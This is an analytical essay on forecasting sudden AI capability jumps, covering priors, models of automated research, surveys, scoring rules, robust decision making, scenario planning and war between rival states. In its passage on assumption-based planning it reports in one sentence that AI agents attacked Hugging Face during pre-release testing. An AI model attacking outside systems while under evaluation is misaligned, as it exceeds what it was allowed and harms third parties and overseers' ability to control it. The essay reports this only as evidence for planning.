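Historians usually date the start of AI research to a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College. If each year since then counts as one failed attempt to build AGI, then after 70 failures Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/72 chance, or about 1.4%, of success in the next year.

In a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson showed why this is too high. The same rule would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year, but ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly. It would also have given them a 91% chance within ten years, or 99% if the rule counted months instead of years, and the choice of calendar unit shouldn't matter.

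Davidson's alternative, which he calls a semi-informative prior, lets the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first attempt. If that chance is 1/N, then after n failures the chance on the next attempt is

1 / (N + n/v),

where v controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example that starts from 1/100. After a hundred failures, the chance falls to 1/200 if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10. Davidson mostly uses a v of 1 and a first-year chance of 1/300. Seventy years without success then give 1/370, or about 0.27%, for the next year.

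| Chance in the first year | Next year, after 70 failures | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 0.59% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% |

The answer depends mostly on the first-year chance, which Davidson chose by comparing AGI with other ambitious goals. In one comparison, he listed 11 achievements that scientific fields had deliberately pursued and found that their median completion time was 75 years. He considered all his comparisons fairly weak and thought a first-year chance anywhere from 1/1,000 to 1/100 was reasonable.

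The estimate also depends on what counts as an attempt. In another version, Davidson counted each 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system as one attempt. Computing power was growing so fast that the next decade would contain many attempts, and his estimated chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 15%. His weighted average of several versions, with some weight on AGI being impossible, was 8%.

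The method gives the waiting time a fat tail. When v = 1, the chance that the first n attempts all fail is (N − 1)/(N − 1 + n). For large n, doubling the wait halves this chance, so the tail index is 1 and the mean wait is infinite.

Davidson deliberately left out evidence of how close AI is to AGI. In 2021 he listed this omission as a reason why the near-term odds were too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. By late 2026 the same omission surely makes them too low. Raising the probability of AGI within a year from 0.27% to 50% requires evidence about 370 times as likely if AGI will arrive in that time as if it won't. Two independent pieces of evidence would be enough if each were about 19 times as likely if AGI will arrive within the year. But evidence is rarely independent when most of it comes from the same few models.

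### Models of automated research

Other forecasters simulate how AI might take over AI research. The best-known simulation comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI automates its own development during 2027. In the group's model, AI first automates coding. It then becomes better than people at research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, and an intelligence explosion follows.

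The original model estimated when the first stage would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizon to the task length that full automation of coding would supposedly require. In April, Kokotajlo (2026), who leads the group, lowered that requirement from three years of human work to one, at an 80% success rate, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. He also estimated that the horizon was doubling every four months.

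Small disagreements about the trend can move the forecast date by years. Suppose the 80% horizon starts at four hours and has to reach a working year, about 2,000 hours. That takes nine doublings, or three years at four months each. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the total falls to about two years, and if each takes 10% more, it rises to four and a half. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that people disagree about this and that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to full automation, so they added a method that extrapolates how much AI speeds up software engineers.

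Thomas Kwa built a simpler alternative. The AI Futures model has 33 parameters, and one of them, which governs whether doublings get easier, can move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa used eight parameters and two equations:

dS/dt = [L / (1 − f)]^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1 / [1 + (H / (C × S))^v].

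S is the efficiency of AI software, L is human labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People concentrate on the tasks that AI can't do, so their effective labour is L/(1 − f). The exponents α and ζ measure the returns to labour and computing, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Effective compute is C × S, and H is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The parameter v measures how quickly f rises with effective compute.

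Kwa's model, published in February, assumed that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. Raising the automated share, f, from 50% to 99% requires effective compute to grow by a factor of 99^(1/v). Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2, so the factor is between about 1,000 and 240 million. At a steady 13-fold a year, this growth would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years. The full model also includes slower growth in chips after 2029 and faster software progress from automation. Its median date for 99% automation is 2032.

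Kwa chose several assumptions that delay this date. In his model, for example, AI never automates all research, and the remaining human work always limits progress. He still concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or someone deliberately slowed it.

That is a lot of confidence to place in a model that Kwa built in about 15 hours and could not test on past data, since AI automated little research before 2025. He drew the uncertain parameters from triangular distributions, which have fixed upper and lower limits and therefore no tails. If the true values lie outside those limits, running more simulations won't help, because the simulations never sample them.

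METR's later study of Anthropic provides a rough check on Kwa's estimates. The AI Futures Project inferred from the study that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. In Kwa's model α is at most 0.35, so a 1.7-fold speed-up requires effective labour to rise at least 4.5-fold and f to be at least 78%. Kwa estimated that f was 25% to 50% in January, and it could reach 78% by the autumn only if several parameters were close to the fast end of their ranges. If the estimate of 1.7 is right, either AI was on an extreme path or Kwa's ranges were too narrow.

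### The update of November 2026

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened the AI Futures Project's forecasts on 10 November. They now give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. All of them expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as a system that a company would rather have, with no human researchers, than have the world's best researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster among them, had given only even odds of such a system before 2029.

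METR's study was the largest single cause of the change. Even Kokotajlo's August model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. The group responded by trying several ways of dating the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | Late 2027 |
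| Extending self-reported gains in productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the productivity gain per point of benchmark score | July or December 2027 |
| Keeping only simulations with a speed-up of 1.7 in November | February 2027 |

These five results depend heavily on data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. If METR overestimated the speed-up, or if Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the dates will be wrong in the same direction. Most of the methods also omit further acceleration from automation, which would make the dates earlier.

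The last row treats the 1.7 as certain, although METR gave a wide range for the total speed-up. Suppose a study like METR's would report such a large effect half the time if it were real and a tenth of the time if it were not. A forecaster who had thought a real effect 4% likely should raise that to 17%, while one who had started at 20% should raise it to 56%. How far the study should move forecasters therefore depends on how much they trusted the August model. They had good reason to distrust it, since Anthropic's documents had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 some weeks before the study.

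Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the update is in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam's evidence that gains in ordinary office work are much slower is another reason for caution.

### Surveys, panels and tournaments

Surveys avoid relying on one model by asking many people. In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In the survey a year earlier, the 50% date had been 2060. But when AI Impacts asked the 2023 group about machines being able to do every occupation, the 50% date was 2116.

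An occupation is a collection of tasks, so a 69-year gap between the two answers makes little sense. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suspects that respondents hadn't thought about it very carefully. Knowing how to build AI is also different from knowing how to forecast it.

Tournaments can identify good forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. These are forecasts of harm, so readers cannot infer from them how large a capability jump either group expected.

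The same commenter gives superforecasters' numbers little weight because they predate ChatGPT and included badly wrong forecasts of computing power. The participants had also proved themselves on near-term political questions. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts* offers some evidence about whether such skill carries over to longer periods, using forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to national borders. Expertise may therefore help in forecasting AI, but forecasters can't assume that it will.

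The institute now also runs a panel that surveys AI experts repeatedly. In its first published results, from late 2025, the average expert gave a 28% chance of slow progress by 2030 and a 23% chance of rapid progress, with AI compressing years of research into days or weeks. The experts answered before METR's study of Anthropic, which led many forecasters to expect faster progress.

Averages like these can hide a split among forecasters. The risk researcher Malcolm Murray argues that averaging can reduce two clusters of forecasts to a single figure that describes neither. Another of the institute's projects brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. The ordinary average is 10% and the geometric mean of the odds is about 1.7%, neither of which is close to what either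 group believed.

The difference affects how far new evidence moves the average. If every forecaster believed 10%, one surprising result might move it a little, but if they were split into two camps, a result that strongly favoured one camp's view of how AI develops could move it a long way. Planners who see only the average also can't tell whether to prepare for a moderate risk or to find out which camp is right. A published forecast should therefore show the whole spread of answers.

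### How earlier forecasts fared

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned one of the first serious tests of AI forecasting in 2021. Professional forecasters predicted scores on MATH, a set of competition math problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. They expected roughly 13% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. The actual score in June 2022 was 50%, close to what they had expected three years later.

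Participants in the 2022 tournament made a similar mistake. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. When models reached that standard in mid-2025, both groups looked too cautious, although the experts had given the outcome almost four times the probability that the superforecasters had.

A forecast can also correctly identify what will drive progress but misjudge the date. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power AGI might need, partly by comparison with the human brain, and how quickly the supply would grow. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with anticipating that more computing power would drive progress, but judges her central date, in the 2050s, about twenty years too late. The date in such a model depends heavily on the assumed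 growth rate. If AGI needs a trillion times as much effective compute as is available today, the wait is about 25 years at threefold annual growth but only 12 at tenfold.

Cotra made detailed forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. A month later, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that her software forecasts already seemed much too conservative. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* likewise reports that two rounds of new models in a row exceeded the author's expectations. One such surprise is normal, but several in the same direction suggest that the forecaster keeps assuming a trend that is too slow.

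Other forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. They estimated that AI was speeding up research by only 17% as much as they had predicted. Yet by November they judged that speed-up to be five months ahead of the scenario. A forecaster who had dismissed *AI 2027* because of the February grade would have been wrong about the research speed-up, its most important quantity.

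The group had already overcorrected in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which forecast full coding automation three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because the group expected AI to speed up research less before then. METR's estimate contradicted that assumption eleven months later.

Few people predicted the 2026 speed-up well. Mowshowitz points out that Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 and that METR's investigators had not expected substantial acceleration. They reported a total speed-up of about 1.9, though the low end of their range was 1.3, which was the high end of Greenblatt's.

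Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 is still unresolved, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at about 6%. If powerful AI doesn't arrive by then, the result will hardly distinguish a forecaster who said 6% from one who said 1%.

### Why a 1% forecast is hard to score

Forecasting contests often use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If an unlikely event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001, both nearly perfect. If the event does happen, the scores are 0.980 and 0.998, which are almost equally bad, even though the second forecast gave the event a tenth of the probability.

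A logarithmic score penalizes that second mistake much more. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. When the event happens, a forecast of 1% receives a penalty of 4.6 points and a forecast of one in a million receives 13.8. But no scoring rule can provide much information from events that almost never occur.

Suppose a forecaster has made many independent predictions of 1%, and a judge wants to know whether the true chance is some other number. The judge accepts a 5% risk of error either way.

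| True chance if the forecaster is wrong | Forecasts needed to tell |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 60 |
| 2% | About 1,600 |
| 0.1% | About 630 |

A judge could tell from a few dozen questions that a forecaster's probabilities were far too low, but distinguishing a 1% chance from a 2% chance would take 80 years at 20 questions a year. Testing forecasts about AI would take even longer, because one breakthrough in training could settle many questions at once, so they wouldn't be independent tests. The forecasters, the technology and the methods would change long before the test was complete.

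Organisers can ask about more common events that should precede the rare one, such as a model reaching a capability six months earlier than its company forecast. A good record on those questions is some reason to trust a forecaster, but it is weaker evidence about their forecasts of the tail, because someone can predict small surprises well without knowing how often they turn into very large ones.

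### Yes-or-no odds and exposure

Taleb's quarrel with Tetlock goes further than the difficulty of scoring. In 2022 Taleb and his colleagues called superforecasting a "masquerade" and argued that even a perfect yes-or-no forecast does not measure exposure, meaning how much someone stands to lose. If losses X follow a power law with tail index α above 1, the part of the expected loss that comes from events larger than K is

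P(X > K) × K × α / (α − 1).

Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will cost more than $1 billion next year.

| Tail index of the losses | Expected loss from attacks above $1 billion |
|---|---|
| 3 | $15 million |
| 1.5 | $30 million |
| 1.1 | $110 million |
| 1 or below | Infinite, without a cap |

The yes-or-no forecast is correct in every row. An insurer that set aside $15 million would have enough money in the first row and be ruinously short in the third. The forecaster would earn the same score in both, because the score depends only on whether losses pass $1 billion.

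Tournament organisers could ask about several thresholds and infer α from the answers. With α at 1.5, the chance of losing more than $10 billion is 0.032%, and with α at 1.1 it is 0.079%. Telling those two probabilities apart, with the same 5% risk of error, would take about 25,000 independent questions. Asking about more thresholds helps people state their beliefs about exposure, but it doesn't provide a practical way to check those beliefs.

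Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied that superforecasting was never meant to estimate the chances of tail events. The US intelligence agencies that sponsored the original tournaments wanted better answers to questions that would soon resolve, and the organisers deliberately chose events with chances between about 10% and 90%. On more than 400 such questions over four years, average Brier scores were 25% to 70% better than those of rival groups. Tetlock and colleagues accept that their methods probably help less as events get rarer, but say nobody knows at what point the benefit ends.

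They also argue that Taleb cannot avoid using probabilities. His group wants strong precautions only against systemic risks with fat tails and admits that some alarms are frivolous. Deciding which alarms to ignore requires at least an implicit judgment of how likely each disaster is, because otherwise anyone could block any technology by telling a frightening story about it.

They reply by separating the accuracy of a warning from the decision about when to sound it. In their rough example, superforecasters who catch half of all real events raise false alarms in 16% of the cases where nothing happens, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters who catch the same share. These rates come from events that were neither very likely nor very unlikely. If the same skill carried over to an event with a 1% chance, superforecasters would raise about 32 false alarms for every correct one, and ordinary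 forecasters about 61.

Better forecasting would therefore nearly halve the number of false alarms, but about 97% of the superforecasters' warnings would still be wrong. A government should act on them anyway if its response would prevent the disaster and the disaster would cost more than about 33 times as much as the response. To judge this, the government also needs an estimate of the disaster's cost, which a yes-or-no forecast does not include.

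## Planning for shocks that no model contains

A forecast of a capability jump rests on an argument that can be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that a risk calculation gives the chance of a disaster only if the calculation is sound. When the calculated chance is tiny, the possibility of a mistake can matter more than the number itself.

### When the argument is wrong

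Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true. Suppose a model gives a one-in-a-million chance that a new AI system will cause a catastrophe. There is a 1% chance that the model has a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is 1%. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

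or about one in ten thousand. This is a hundred times the model's figure, and 99% of it comes from the possible flaw. Even if the model had given a chance of zero, the total would still be one in ten thousand.

A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Errors can occur in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. In 1954, the designers of the American nuclear test Castle Bravo expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

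One safety study put the chance that an American particle collider would create a planet-destroying form of matter below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, over a million times the estimated risk. After the collider had run for five years, two researchers noticed a mistake that the experts had missed. The study had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would have been around to observe the Earth's destruction. The researchers' corrected argument gave an even lower risk, so the mistake was harmless.

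*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. Suppose the argument behind such a figure has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, and the risk in that case is also one in a million. The total risk is then about 10^−12, almost all of it from the chance that the argument is wrong.

The best protection against a flawed argument is to have other arguments that don't depend on it. Mangano and a colleague gave three reasons why black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would be harmless, each meant to hold if the ones before it failed. If each had a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. Three forecasts of AI progress that all extend METR's time-horizon chart are not independent in this way, because a fault in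 the chart would undermine all of them.

For events that are not extremely unlikely, model error can move an estimate either way. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November. A reader who thought there was a 20% chance that the model was badly wrong, and a 50% chance of the speed-up in that case, would have estimated about 13%. The same adjustment would lower a 90% forecast to 82%.

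### Events of a new kind

The formula requires a guess about what happens if the model is wrong. For one part of that guess, the chance of meeting something entirely new, there is a method that uses data. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking German ciphers during the Second World War. If N is the number of events so far and N₁ is the number that are the only one of their kind, then

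chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ N₁ / N.

Suppose an AI company has logged 200 safety incidents and sorted them by kind, and 12 are the only examples of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is 12/200, or 6%, because an incident picked at random from the log has a 6% chance of being of a kind not found among the other 199.

The estimate assumes that incidents are independent and keep coming from the same source. A more capable model can fail in ways that earlier models could not, and attackers look for new methods once a company blocks the old ones. In either case, 6% would probably be too low. The estimate also does not measure how harmful a new kind of incident would be.

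Another difficulty is that, with so few events, the method's estimate depends mostly on how finely we sort them into kinds. AI Impacts found ten large technological jumps. If each trend counts as its own kind, only the two transatlantic telegraphs share a kind, and the estimated chance that the next jump is of a new kind is 8/10. If we instead group the four ocean crossings, the three giant structures (a pyramid, a ship and a bridge) and the two jumps from new physics, only the Paris Gun stands alone, and the estimate falls to 1/10.

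### Comparing policies by regret

Planners face deep uncertainty when they don't know, or can't agree on, the right model or its probabilities. RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed robust decision making for such cases. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Planners start with a list of policies, run each one through many possible futures on a computer, and look for the conditions in which the policy fails. The usual approach is to predict the future first and then choose the best policy for it.

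The analysts then compare policies by regret:

regret = best result that any policy achieves in a given future − result of the chosen policy in that future.

A robust policy has small regret across a wide range of futures, though it may not be the best in any of them. The table gives invented results for a government choosing between three policies, with the regret in brackets.

| Policy | Slow progress | Fast progress | Sudden jump | Largest regret |
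|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and respond later | 100 (0) | 70 (10) | −100 (140) | 140 |
| Prepare in stages | 80 (20) | 80 (0) | 0 (40) | 40 |
| Start a crash programme now | 20 (80) | 60 (20) | 40 (0) | 80 |

If the government gives slow progress a 70% chance, fast progress 25% and a sudden jump 5%, the expected values are 82.5 for waiting, 76 for preparing in stages and 31 for the crash programme. A government that maximises expected value will wait, one that minimises its largest regret will prepare in stages, and one that judges each option only by its worst result will choose the crash programme, which never scores below 20.

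If the other two futures stay in the same proportion to each other, waiting has the highest expected value only if the chance of a sudden jump is below about 11%. Preparing in stages is best from there up to about 55%, and the crash programme is best above that. A government that can't decide whether the chance is 15% or 40% therefore doesn't need to, because preparing in stages is best at both. Lempert, Popper and Bankes recommend using probabilities like this late in the analysis, to find out how much they would have to change to alter the decision.

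Minimising the largest regret has a serious flaw, because the choice can depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose someone adds a fourth policy, turning the whole economy over to AI defence, which scores 160 in a sudden jump but −100 and −50 in the other futures. Its largest regret is 200, so the rule would not select it. But it raises the best result in a sudden jump from 40 to 160, so the largest regret becomes 160 for preparing in stages and 120 for the crash programme. The government would now switch to the crash programme, although neither policy has changed. The RAND researchers also warn that the rule can give too much weight to very unlikely disasters. They therefore look for policies with small regret in most futures and describe the exceptions.

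Real analyses use far more than three futures. *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025) tested 81 packages of automation policy across thousands of simulated futures, measuring economic growth and inequality. The best-performing packages all strongly encouraged improving how machines do the tasks they already perform, whichever goal Sytsma used to judge them. Whether to also encourage the automation of new tasks depended mainly on how hard those tasks were to automate and how quickly automation spread. A government could act on the first finding now and collect data on those two conditions.

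Thousands of futures from one economic model still share that model's assumptions. If the model has no mechanism for a cyberattack that shuts down the banks, no setting of its parameters will produce one. The RAND researchers say their method is most vulnerable when the set of futures isn't diverse enough, and they would rather include some impossible futures than leave out an important one. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a 2026 proposal on LessWrong, recommends the method for AI governance but warns that if many organisations adapt the same software model, they may all be unprepared for the same event.

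A plan can help with an event that nobody has modelled if it deals with consequences rather than causes. A hospital that can work for a week without its computers is better protected against an AI-enabled attack, a software fault or a solar storm, and nobody has to predict which one will happen.

### Scenarios, stress tests and warning indicators

A scenario is a consistent story about how the future might unfold, and planners normally use several. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five, covering slower progress, continued progress and a take-off. For the original 2023 version, the office chose five uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, which made 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, and experts chose the final five by vote from a shortlist of 13. The new version treats job losses and AI adoption as separate uncertainties,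 making six in total.

In the take-off scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. Less than five months after the office published its scenarios, the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance of something very similar before 2028. At the slow end of the office's scale for 2030, AI supports discoveries but cannot drive breakthroughs by itself, yet OpenAI's Astra solved ten major open problems in mathematics two months after publication. The office stresses that the scenarios are not predictions, so neither the forecast nor Astra's results refute them. But a department that tested its plans only against these five scenarios would not learn whether the plans could survive a take-off in 2027.

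Stress testing means taking a plan and looking for conditions that break it. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes an exercise on jobs in which participants examined proposals against two futures, including a "Fast" one where jobs disappear more quickly than new ones appear. Participants asked what governments should start now that would hold up in both, revised a list of proposals in small groups, and voted. The votes show what participants found promising, which is weaker evidence than a simulation of how each proposal would perform.

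A more systematic kind of stress test, called assumption-based planning, begins by listing what must be true for a plan to work. For example, a plan to inspect AI models just before their public release assumes that they can do little harm before then. That assumption failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing. For each weak assumption, planners look for actions that make it less likely to fail, precautions in case it does, and warning signs to watch for.

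Signposts, or warning indicators, are most useful when planners decide beforehand how they will respond. One example is Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven research, which is two years of progress in one year. Its history also shows how hard such indicators are to read. METR's figure fell just short of the threshold, and Anthropic later announced that it had crossed the threshold, based partly on expectations about future models.

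METR's time horizon is another candidate trigger. The Government Office for Science calls it a useful signal of rapid progress in structured fields such as software, but says it does not directly measure messier work or how quickly people adopt AI. The estimates can also be too imprecise to trigger a decision. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide that a government that had promised to act when the time horizon reached 24 hours could not have known whether to do so.

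A good indicator must also leave enough time to respond. Li and colleagues' ideal observer needed about 11 months to confirm that progress was accelerating, out of an expected 17 months before an intelligence explosion. A government that waited for this confirmation before starting a one-year project would finish about six months after the expected explosion. According to the LessWrong proposal, secrecy by developers or governments may also hide a signpost until it is already time to act. Governments therefore have to begin slow preparations without a clear warning and can wait for an indicator only when the preparations are quick.

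### Evidence that planning helps

Companies have used scenarios since the 1960s, but MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* calls evidence of their effect on executives' judgment almost nonexistent. It describes how UPS managers bought a chain with more than 3,500 shops in 2001, largely because of a scenario about a deregulated, globalised market. The example doesn't show that the scenario improved their decision.

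The best field evidence comes from freight transport. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014) describes workshops that Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues ran for American planning agencies choosing investments for the next 30 years. Experts judged a list of roads, ports and railways before the workshop, after working through one scenario, and after seeing the results from all of them. In two of the studies, 55% and 69% of the judgments changed between the first round and the last. The second study measured confidence precisely, and the average barely moved, from 81.1% to 81.4%.

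After considering a single scenario, the freight experts viewed investments that were useful in it more favourably and the others less favourably. After several scenarios, they preferred more flexible ways of investing. The workshops had no control group, and nobody will know for decades whether the new judgments were better. The first result is still a reason for caution in AI policy, where one vivid story such as *AI 2027* can reach many officials. If officials respond as the freight experts did, they will favour whatever would help in that story, so they should read at least one very different story before deciding.

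In an experiment with 252 graduate management students, Meissner and Wulf (2013) found that scenario planning made the students less sensitive to how a choice was worded and improved the quality of their decisions more than traditional strategy tools did. But Phadnis and colleagues note that the students rated that quality themselves. Two earlier experiments with students gave conflicting results on whether scenarios raise or lower confidence. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward*, a review of research on whether scenarios help public policy, ends with suggestions for building up the evidence.

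Governments could collect better evidence on AI within a year or two by randomly assigning some policy teams to a scenario exercise and others to ordinary planning. Outsiders would then judge all the plans against the surprises that followed, without knowing which team wrote which plan.

### Objections and replies

Critics of worst-case reasoning object that it can justify almost anything. In the example at the start of this section, if the risk given a flawed model is assumed to be 50% instead of 1%, the total risk rises from one in ten thousand to one in two hundred, and no data rule out the 50% figure. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what figure to use for the Large Hadron Collider. As with the dismal theorem, the conclusion can depend entirely on one quantity that nobody can measure.

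They reply that nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, or that holding on to it won't. With no plausible mechanism in either direction, the two risks cancel out. This reply only partly works for AI, where there are plausible mechanisms on both sides. Waiting could leave a government defenceless, while a crash programme could lead engineers to skip tests and cause an accident. Planners therefore have to compare the dangers of acting with those of waiting. Measuring regret helps because it includes the harm from overreacting, which is why the crash programme in the table scores so badly if progress is slow.

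Leaders can prepare for the worst without acting as though it were certain. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) recommends that national security leaders be ready to adapt their plans, whether they are bullish or bearish about AI. Much of that preparation, such as drafting emergency powers or rehearsing a response, wastes few resources if the worst never happens.

A second objection is that the people who use scenarios also choose them. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, reduced 25 possible influences on AI to nine yes-or-no questions, which allow 512 combinations, and then grouped the ones it considered plausible and relevant into about ten types of future. It left out of the nine "discontinuous take-off", in which a developer goes from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. It also excluded futures in which powerful open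 models do not lead to large-scale misuse, saying they were less relevant to policy rather than unlikely. Both choices are defensible, but a reader who relies on the result will only see futures in which powerful open models lead to large-scale misuse.

RAND uses a computer to search for futures in which the favoured policy fails. This reduces bias from planners who want to protect the policy, but people still decide which variables the program can change. Ord and colleagues suggest a separate team to argue that the risk is real. Planners could combine the two approaches by letting opponents of a policy add variables to the model before the search begins.

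The hardest objection to answer is that planners who refuse to state probabilities still rely on them. The Government Office for Science deliberately gives no likelihoods for its scenarios, yet a department with a limited budget must still decide how much to spend on preparing for a take-off. In the table, a government that maximises expected value and prepares in stages is implicitly assuming that the chance of a sudden jump is above 11%. Tetlock and colleagues made much the same argument against Taleb when defending scored forecasts.

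Lempert, Popper and Bankes largely accept this. They want decision-makers to know which futures they are treating as unimportant when they choose a policy. They delay assigning probabilities because they think subjective probabilities represent people's knowledge poorly when many uncertainties depend on one another. In their view, probabilities become more useful once the analysis has narrowed these uncertainties to a few. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) hopes such methods can repair "fractured conversations" among experts, officials and the public.

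A government could meet the objection by publishing the break-even probability along with its decision. An official who put the chance of a sudden jump at 15% and one who put it at 40% could then both support preparing in stages without settling their disagreement. An official who put it at 5% would still prefer to wait, and would have to argue with the others about the probability.

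## How expected jumps affect peace between rival states

An expected capability jump can affect relations between states before it happens. If a government expects a rival to become much stronger, it may attack while it still has a good chance of winning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) argues that competition over AI depends on what leaders expect as well as what AI can already do. Leaders who expect gradual progress that others can copy will probably settle for export controls, espionage and industrial policy, but those who fear that a rival could gain a permanent lead have reasons to weaken their own safety rules or to disrupt the rival's laboratories first.

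### Why a rising state cannot buy peace

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is nearly always a deal that both would prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would suffer losses of 10 in the fighting. Each expects 40 from a war, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than 40. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) examines why states sometimes miss such deals. They may bluff about their strength or resolve, or be unable to trust each other to keep the deal, which is called a commitment problem.

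A rising state would like to promise that it will still share fairly once it is stronger. But nobody can enforce a promise between states, and the stronger it gets, the more it gains by demanding a better deal. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that if power shifts far and fast enough, the rising state is certain to want to break its word. Its rival can foresee this and fights while it still has the advantage.

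A simple model with two periods, before and after the shift, shows when this happens. Let the total value of what the states are disputing be 1, and let w be the share of that value that falls before the shift. The declining state's chance of winning a war is p now and q later, and a war would cost it c. If it attacks now, it expects

p − c.

If it waits, the most its rival can offer is everything until the shift. After that, the declining state gets a share that matches its new odds. Waiting is therefore worth at most

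w + (1 − w) × q.

The declining state attacks if the first amount is larger, which is the same as

(1 − w) × (p − q) > w × (1 − p) + c.

The left side is the fall in the declining state's odds, discounted because it affects only the value that comes after the shift. The right side is the extra amount the rival can concede before the shift, plus the cost of war. The table assumes even odds today, a war that costs 10% of the total value, and a discount rate of 5% a year.

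| Years until the shift | Fall in its odds that makes the declining state attack |
|---|---|
| 0 | More than 10 percentage points |
| 1 | More than 13 |
| 5 | More than 28 |
| 10 | It never attacks |

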